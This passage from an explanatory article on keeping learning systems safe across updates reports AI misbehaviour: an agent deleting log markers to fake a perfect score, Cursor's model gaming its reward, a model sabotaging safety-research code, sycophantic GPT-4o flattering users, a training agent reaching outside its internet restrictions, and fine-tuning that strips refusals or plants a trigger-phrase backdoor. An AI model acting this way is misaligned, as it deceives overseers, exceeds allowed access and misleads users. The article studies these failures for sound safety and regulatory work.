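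The agent can get one step further with a stronger theory. If it uses $T$ plus the axiom that everything $T$ proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses $T$ alone. But that successor can only approve one with an even weaker theory. An agent that starts with ten such layers can approve a chain of ten successors, the last of which cannot approve another.

### Ways round Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored ways to keep a chain of successors going. In one, the agent's theory contains an unspecified number $k$, which drops by one with each successor. Because $k$ has no fixed value, every generation can use the same design. However, each agent proves only that things will stay safe for $k$ more steps, not that they will stay safe forever.

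Other constructions use an endless sequence of theories, each of which can justify relying on the next, but these can lead to the opposite failure. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. It may reason that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed this "procrastination paradox" alongside the Löbian obstacle and offered only partial solutions to both.

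Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can describe its own probabilities almost exactly, which a theory that uses only true and false can't do for its own truth values. Their proof shows that such a system exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable method, logical induction, whose probabilities come to agree with its own expected future probabilities. That result holds in the limit of unlimited time, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular update is safe.

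Limiting the length of proofs doesn't automatically remove the obstacle either, because in 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. So the time limit that made the self-referential program fail doesn't solve this problem.

The obstacle arises when an update replaces the verifier and the old verifier has to approve every proof the new one will ever accept. It doesn't arise when a fixed verifier checks what each new version does without relying on that version's own reasoning. For example, α,β-CROWN can check the thousandth version of an ACAS Xu network in the same way as the first, because the network doesn't produce any proofs and the verifier hasn't changed. A developer who wants to replace the verifier can avoid the obstacle by keeping a small proof checker fixed. The new verifier can then use any method to search for proofs, as long as it submits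 each one to the old checker.

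## What experiments and deployed systems show about updates

A fixed proof checker can protect any precisely stated property, but training can also change properties that nobody thought to state. Researchers look for such changes by measuring the same behaviour before and after an update. The better experiments also compare the result with that of a similar update without the suspected cause.

The oldest finding of this kind is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a digit, then taught it to add two. After a few rounds of training on the second task, it got almost none of the first sums right, because the loss measured only the new answers. The Frozen Lake experiment showed the same effect in a safety property.

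### Safety training that wears off

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Many then let customers fine-tune the models, or train them further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects the refusals. They put 330 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

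Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, at a cost of less than $0.20. Harmless data had a weaker version of the same effect as this attack. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of requests that got the most harmful grade of answer rose from under 6% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2. Both models are obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The researchers concluded that even a model with impeccable safety training may not stay safe after a customer fine-tunes it.

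### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a side effect of fine-tuning that they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

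A control model fine-tuned on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so further training on code wasn't the cause. A second control model was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the requests in its training examples openly asked for insecure code for a computer security class. It gave almost no misaligned answers. The broad effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which no test of the code itself would have detected.

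The 20% applies to questions the researchers had selected. On a larger set they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, this model looked almost completely normal, so a developer who tested it without knowing the phrase would have approved the update.

Other teams soon reproduced the effect. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. They saw the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the misalignment, which should help a developer who already knows that something has gone wrong.

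Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a way to learn the narrow task without the broad harm. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong run that preserved broad alignment better at a similar or lower training loss. They also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found that the update shifted them in largely similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which may help explain why the damage spreads. The researchers could predict which questions would later get worse answers from activations recorded before fine-tuning. If that result holds more widely, developers could use it to decide which tests to run on an update.

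The narrow training in these experiments was deliberately bad, but ordinary training can reward bad behaviour by accident. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and when they later asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. In a comparison run where the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as often, but the wider misbehaviour fell by at least three quarters.

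### Agents that change themselves

Some systems change their behaviour without changing their weights. An agent built on a language model may keep notes on past tasks and read them before the next one, or write small programs for itself and reuse them. A proof about the weights stays valid when the notes change, because the notes are part of the input. But the proof applies to the agent's behaviour only if its precondition covers every set of notes the agent could accumulate.

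In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that modify their own weights, memory, tools or working procedures. A coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder refused about 99% of harmful coding requests before it began to learn from a memory of its own work, and about 54% afterwards. Other agents wrote tools with security holes and later reused those tools in tasks where the holes mattered. The researchers found such problems even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time.

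Also in 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it doesn't need a proof that a change helps. It scores new versions on a set of programming tasks and keeps every version that can still edit code, even if the score is low. It is more likely to build further versions from those that score well. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

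In a separate run, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which the agent claimed to have used a tool, such as a test program, when it had not. Their scoring program detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's log. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers caught this because they had kept every version and a record of its changes. They could not have caught it from the score alone.

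The researchers measured behaviour on samples of prompts and found that it had changed. The changes didn't break any formal certificate, because nobody had proved that GPT-4o would give acceptable answers or that the coding agent would keep refusing harmful requests. A sound proof covering the new weights and the new notes would have ruled out the changes, but no verifier can handle models of this size, and nobody has written a full specification for this behaviour.

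### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, both in dense air and near the edge of space. In dense air, a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, but in very thin air the same movement has almost no effect. One of the three X-15s had a controller, the MH-96, that adapted to this difference. For each axis of rotation, it adjusted a number called the gain, which sets how far the tail surfaces move in response to a given rate of rotation.

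According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It had only one adjustable number per axis, so it was about as simple as a self-updating system can be.

A toy calculation shows why the gain has to come down again in thicker air. Let $q$ be the rate of rotation, $K$ the gain and $e$ the effect of the tail at the current height. In each time step, the correction changes the rotation to

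$$q_{\text{new}} = (1 - Ke)\,q$$

The rotation dies out as long as $Ke$ is between 0 and 2. In thin air, with $e = 0.1$, the gain can be as high as 20. If the aircraft descends to where $e = 0.5$, the limit drops to 4. A gain still at 19 then multiplies the rotation by −8.5 at every step, so each correction overshoots and leaves a larger rotation than before. The one-weight model overshot in the same way when its learning rate was too high. Because a real tail has a limited range and speed, the motion eventually stops growing and becomes violent swings between those limits, which engineers call a limit cycle.

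NASA credits the controller with a nearly constant response in essentially all aerodynamic conditions, without requiring accurate prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In the same report, NASA lists two weaknesses. The pilot's own commands could lower the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes rose above the critical value, which made the aircraft's motions grow. NASA attributes the second problem to nonlinear behaviour in the mechanical parts and saturation in the electronics.

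On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a newly added experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, while ground control kept telling him he was on course. The aircraft drifted sideways as it passed its peak, which NASA puts at 266,000 feet, or about 81 kilometres. Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin.

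The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in a steep upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the controller's oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but they also blame decisions made by people. They trace the electrical disturbance that started the sequence to managers who had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control of the small rockets that steered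 the aircraft at high altitude, and the evidence indicates that he forgot.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour with a detailed simulation of the MH-96, and used the simulation to develop an adaptive design that they describe as provably correct. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the crash as the only fatal one up to then involving an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

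The 64 flights without a loss before the accident were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. Even if they had been independent trials under identical conditions, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the risk of a loss was below about 4.6% per flight. But the conditions varied, and the accident flight was the first high-altitude flight on which anyone had operated the experiment that caused the arcing.

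### Neural networks that learned in flight

Four decades later, NASA tested a much more cautious design on a modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and three small neural networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. Each network was a weighted sum of its inputs, with 23 weights in all. The weights changed up to 80 times a second by the rule

$$\dot W = -G\,\big(U_{\text{err}}\, B_a + L\,|U_{\text{err}}|\,W\big)$$

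Here $U_{\text{err}}$ is a signal based on the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired responses, $B_a$ contains the network's inputs, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero. The engineers clipped each weight to a fixed range, as in the one-weight example. They also added dead zones so the networks ignored errors small enough to occur in ordinary flying.

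*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes how a team prepared an improved adaptive controller for flight. A mathematical proof showed that the learning algorithm would keep the weights and the tracking error bounded. But bounded weights can still make an aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly, so the team also tested the software against written requirements, first in simulation and then on the flight hardware.

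The main concern was a fault that would make a network suddenly demand the full movement of a control surface. Simulations introduced this fault at half-second intervals throughout each manoeuvre, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. The first safety monitor switched the networks off when the aircraft exceeded preset limits. In one simulation it acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g.

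The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which keeps each network's command inside a window that can move only slowly. Commands can change at any speed within the window. If a command would go past the edge, the limiter holds it there and learning stops. If this lasts more than a fraction of a second, the aircraft returns to conventional control. With the limiter, the peak in the same simulated fault fell to about 2.3 g. Like a shield, the limiter works regardless of what the networks have learned. During flights, engineers in the control room could watch the networks' weights on a screen.

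In earlier flights, in 2006, NASA had tested the networks with a simulated failure. The flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports how two pilots rated the aircraft, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while holding formation with another aircraft. With no failure, both gave it a 2 for precise tracking.

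| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Failure, no learning | Failure, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° from normal | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| 0° from normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from normal | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from normal | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning generally improved the response in pitch but brought no consistent improvement overall. In two of his three flights, Pilot B met a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep reinforcing each other. The pilots were learning too, and Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between his first and second attempts without help from the networks. Two pilots and six flights are too few to measure how often a problem occurs, though the ratings can reveal that it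 exists.

The team traced the oscillation to a single weight, which fed roll information into the pitch command. This weight had grown because it reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it also distorted the roll response. A larger second weight would have cancelled the distortion. That weight hardly changed, however, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much.

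In another series of flights, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the front, respond to the angle of the nose. Learning helped in these flights, according to Bosworth's measurements in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. At the most severe setting tested both with and without learning, the control loop could lose about 44% of its gain before becoming unstable when learning was on, compared with about 18% when it was off.

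However, when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the weights changed further and raised the gain again. This brought the response closer to the desired one but reduced the safety margin against too much gain. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually set off vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule contained no measure of that margin, so it would have reacted only once oscillations had begun. The stability figures also describe a controller with frozen weights, because the analysis fixed them at their average over the manoeuvre.

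The aircraft came through all this safely. In summary slides, Bosworth reports that the system generally behaved as predicted, and that the safety monitors switched it off only after very aggressive pilot inputs. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, who went on to test improved designs, write in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the system provided little or no benefit when control surfaces failed.

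### An update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

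OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release the update. It had run automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts, and an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new model. The automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the model, but some of the experts felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the positive results over the experts' impressions.

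The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because both used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on these ratings, and the test used them along with users' preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the same bias affects both the training and the test, and a larger test would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

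OpenAI also believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. In the one-weight model, for example, the weight starts at 0.4 and two updates each add 0.08. Each update stays within the limit of 0.5 when tested separately, but together they raise the weight to 0.56, which exceeds it. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but not for the property that had changed.

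After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. These measures cover sycophancy, and they may also catch a new kind of failure if an expert notices it and the company listens. OpenAI's own account gives no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

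### A new version every five hours

GPT-4o received only a handful of major updates in its first year, but some products now change much faster. In March 2026 the code editor company Cursor described how it retrains its AI coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current version. The system turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and produces a new version as often as every five hours.

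Cursor runs automated tests on each new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases the version if they find no significant regression. Jackson and colleagues don't give the threshold for a significant regression or the chance that the tests miss one. At full speed, the system would produce 100 versions in three weeks, so even a small chance of accepting a harmful one each time could add up. Most versions are presumably harmless, which lowers the risk, but nobody outside the company can calculate the risk.

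The reported gains are modest. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases in which the model learned to exploit the reward. In one, the system initially discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

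In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so a model that asked a question instead of editing couldn't lose points for bad code. Composer asked more and more questions and edited less often. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. A gate that compares each version only with the previous one could miss such a decline if every step were small, as in the simulations of bio-creep.

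Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to detect with real users than in a simulated test, because people who want working code will complain when they don't get it. That is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less reassuring for advice or conversation, where users who tried the GPT-4o update rated it well. Anthropic's experiment with cheating suggests that a developer who finds an exploit should repair the reward and also check for wider changes in the model's behaviour.

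### The updates nobody hears about

The controlled experiments show that an update can change properties nobody intended to change. In the emergent misalignment studies, the comparison with secure code also shows that the content of the training data caused the change. But these experiments don't show how often a careful developer's updates will go wrong, because the researchers chose their data and conditions to look for an effect. A company that screens its training data and tests the updated model broadly may face a much lower risk.

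Published incidents don't establish that rate either, because the total number of updates is unknown. Hardly anyone reports an update after which nothing went wrong. Ten serious public failures in a year would be 1% of 1,000 updates but only 0.01% of 100,000.

The number of failures is uncertain too. People quickly noticed the change in GPT-4o, partly because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a hospital's diagnostic model became slightly worse for a rare group of patients, the failure might never be reported. Companies also choose which failures to describe, and they may prefer those they have already fixed.

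Where the number of updates is known, it is usually too small to estimate a failure rate precisely. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. If the withdrawn version was one of the five, the observed failure rate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

A company that updates as often as Cursor could provide much better evidence by publishing the same measurements for every version, including the uneventful ones. If it released 300 versions in a row without a serious failure, which would take about two months, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates fail, provided that the updates are comparable and the measurements would have revealed a failure. Neither five nor 300 perfect scores on a test set that didn't measure sycophancy would have provided evidence about sycophancy.

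## What regulators and developers ask of systems that keep learning

A regulator can demand measurements that companies have little reason to publish. It also has to decide when an updated system counts as a new product that needs new approval. Aviation agencies, the FDA and the European Union set different thresholds for this. AI developers have also begun to write their own rules for models still in training.

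### Aviation: new assurance for every version

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024 as a plan, not a regulation. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA avoids the terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think "online" means connected to the internet.

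Even learned AI doesn't fit the usual method of certification. Engineers normally start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and component, and trace every part of the design back to a requirement. Nobody can trace the thousands of weights in a neural network this way. The FAA still expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they mainly require that a system does its job and that failures have acceptable effects. But the industry has no agreed way to show that learned AI meets those requirements.

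Under one approach the FAA is exploring, the designer must argue that a system has three properties. "Intent" means the designer has defined the right behaviour, "correctness" means the system behaves as defined, and "innocuity" means nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. The emergent misalignment experiments show why. The model learned to write insecure code, as its trainers intended, but it also began to recommend violence.

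The designer of a learned AI system has to assure it before use, for all the conditions it will meet during the product's life, and then monitor it in service. The designer may use data from flights to train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance, which limits how often the system can change. A product with a new version every five hours, like Cursor's, would need an assurance process that takes less than five hours. The FAA therefore wants methods that scale the assurance work to the extent of the revision. Tools such as IVAN, which reuse parts of an earlier proof, could help with that.

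Nobody can assess each version of a learning AI system before it goes into use, so the FAA concludes that the assurance has to address the learning itself. It worries that such a system could get worse in service, or learn something false, or something true only in unusual conditions. The designer would have to build safety into either the system's operating environment, for example with a shield, or the learning process, for example with a certified region of weights. The FAA doesn't name either example. It suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for instance to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

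The FAA gives research on assuring learning AI a lower priority than work on learned AI. In 2024 it estimated that methods for safety-critical learned AI might be ready in three to five years, and that research on assuring learning AI would probably stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. In the meantime, it wants companies to gain experience where failures do the least harm, such as on experimental aircraft and small drones. NASA's flights with learning networks are an example of this lower-risk use.

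The roadmap also calls for research on runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a system's output and a backup takes over if the output crosses a limit. The FAA asks why designers wouldn't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. One answer is that a safe controller may be much less useful, as with the shield that made a car brake earlier than necessary on a dry road.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued a concept paper with guidance for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). The second edition, from March 2024, applies to models frozen at the time of approval and leaves out learning in service. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third edition among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

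EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. These terms describe whether the training data come with correct answers, so a model of either kind could be frozen at approval or keep training in service.

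Manufacturers also need a technical standard that specifies what evidence to produce. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. It published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a list of definitions in 2024. The committee's August 2025 slides for the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for the standard, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of 2026. EUROCAE's June 2026 annual report still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The FAA describes it as a standard for learned AI, so none of these documents gives a company an accepted way to certify an aircraft system that learns in service.

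### Medicine: approving changes in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its device's model every month might need twelve reviews a year. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later.

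The plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether they will happen automatically, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt separately. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol controls the risks. It must also cover the combined effect of the changes, because changes can interact. OpenAI suspects that such a combination made its GPT-4o update sycophantic.

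An example the FDA published in 2019 shows the limits of a plan. A hospital monitor warns staff when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. A retrained version that passes the agreed tests can go into use without another review. If the manufacturer later wants to advertise that the software can also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, it needs a new review, because the plan didn't cover that use.

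A real example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the 2022 law, and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA also required other devices of the same type to have a protocol for future changes, with metrics and acceptance criteria.

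FDA approval covers both a process and a limited set of results. The FDA can't examine the future weights or the data that will produce them, so it reviews the procedure for making and testing new versions. The manufacturer may use that procedure only for the listed changes. It may release a version only if the version meets the criteria, so the procedure is in effect an update gate.

How much safety this provides depends on the statistics in the protocol. Suppose a retrained model must find at least 90% of sick patients, and the manufacturer tests each version on 1,000 new sick patients with 95% confidence. With the one-sided Hoeffding margin of 0.039, a version passes if it finds at least 93.9% of them. If ten successive versions all fell slightly below 90%, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 40%. The three-part format doesn't limit this total chance, so a careful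 manufacturer would include an error budget in the protocol.

The 2022 law prevents one form of bio-creep. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, so that a gradually weakened version doesn't become the standard for later devices. The rule doesn't apply to updates within a plan, where the manufacturer's own criteria have to prevent bio-creep.

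### The EU AI Act: planned and unplanned changes

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use for hiring, lending and medical care. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

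Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the Act explicitly exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

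The exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but supervision is weaker for many systems. Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring. They therefore decide which changes to plan and whether an unplanned change affects compliance, although the authorities can inspect their work later. An inspector could check a provider's work against a plan that specified the permitted error rates, the tests and the response to a failed test, but not against a bare promise to "retrain the model regularly".

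The Act also requires providers of systems whose outputs influence their later training data to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for future operations. Providers must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants from two equally qualified groups, A and B. An early version is biased, so recruiters interview 80 people from A and 20 from B. They hire a quarter of each, or 20 from A and 5 from B. If the next version is trained on the list of hires, 80% of whom came from A, it may keep favoring that group. If the developer compares success rates among those interviewed, both groups have a rate of 25%. This removes the bias that comes from counting hires, but the data still exclude applicants who weren't interviewed. The developer may therefore need recruiters to interview some low-ranked applicants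 as well.

An assessment of the first batch of data may find no fault, as in the example of the one-weight model whose users kept asking for more. The duty on feedback loops therefore makes sense only if it applies to a sequence of updates.

Providers don't yet have to comply with these rules. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For aviation, the Act's requirements take effect separately, through EASA's rules.

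For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission measures change differently, by computing power. Its 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to behaviour. The threshold determines who has a provider's legal duties, and a developer who used it to decide whether to test a model again would miss changes as small as training on ten examples, which was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

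### Safety cases

The regimes so far specify which evidence companies must produce and when. A safety case is a document that explains why the evidence is enough. It starts with a claim about a system in a particular setting, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence and an argument linking that evidence to the claim. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries including oil and gas and military aviation have since adopted it. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and test results or analyses at the bottom.

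In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for making such an argument about a machine-learning component. Their example is a car that has to detect pedestrians near a crossing. AMLAS has six stages, and an update affects some of them much more than others:

| Stage | Work for the pedestrian detector | After retraining on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide what the car needs from the detector | Still valid if the car's use is the same |
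| Requirements | Set measurable limits, such as a maximum position error | Still valid if the car's use is the same |
| Data | Show that the data are accurate and cover the relevant conditions | New evidence for the added data |
| Model learning | Justify the type of model and how developers trained it | New evidence for this training run |
| Verification | Check the model using data that its developers haven't seen | New tests, or a proof that covers the new weights |
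| Deployment | Integrate the detector into the car and monitor it | New integration tests |

Developers can keep the parts of the argument that don't depend on the weights. A change in the car's use can invalidate more of the argument than new weights can. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a country with heavy snow, the old requirements may be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

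AMLAS deals with supervised learning, where the training data exist before training begins. A component that learns from rewards produces its own data by acting, so AMLAS's data stage would have to cover situations that depend on what the component learns. Researchers proposed an extension for reinforcement learning in 2025.

### A claim about the training run

Safety cases for the most capable AI models, which developers call "frontier" models, began as arguments about release. But Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, already wanted developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and they defined development to include training.

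Verifying the training process became more urgent in 2026. During reinforcement learning, an agent may run programs and use online services while it is still learning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent working on a training task reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Even a perfect test of the finished model could not have prevented this incident, because the model acted during training.

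The one-weight model shows the difference. It starts at $w = 0.4$ and trains on four examples with $x = 1$, the first two with label 1 and the last two with label 0. With the usual learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.4 to 0.52, 0.62, 0.49 and finally 0.39. The finished model is within the limit of 0.5, but two of the earlier versions were not. Those versions did no harm if nobody used them, but if each version controlled a machine while it learned, the machine exceeded its limit twice.

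A claim about the run therefore has to cover every version that acts:

$$\text{for all } t \le T: \quad \psi(\theta_t, E_t)$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and $\psi(\theta_t, E_t)$ is the statement that a model with weights $\theta_t$ does no unacceptable harm in the training environment $E_t$. This has the same form as a claim about a sequence of updates, but it includes the environment because the same model might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with internet access.

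Nobody knows the intermediate weights before the run starts, and no verifier can handle models of this size. The argument therefore has to rely mainly on measures that work regardless of what the model has learned, such as limiting what it can access and stopping the run if it misbehaves. As with a shield, the argument fails if its assumptions about the environment are wrong, as they were when the internet restrictions had a gap.

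Monitoring can limit the damage when an assumption fails, but only if it detects the failure soon enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. That could stop an attack that takes hours but can't prevent an action that takes a second, just as the monitor in the car detected the weak brakes too late to avoid the wall.

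On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

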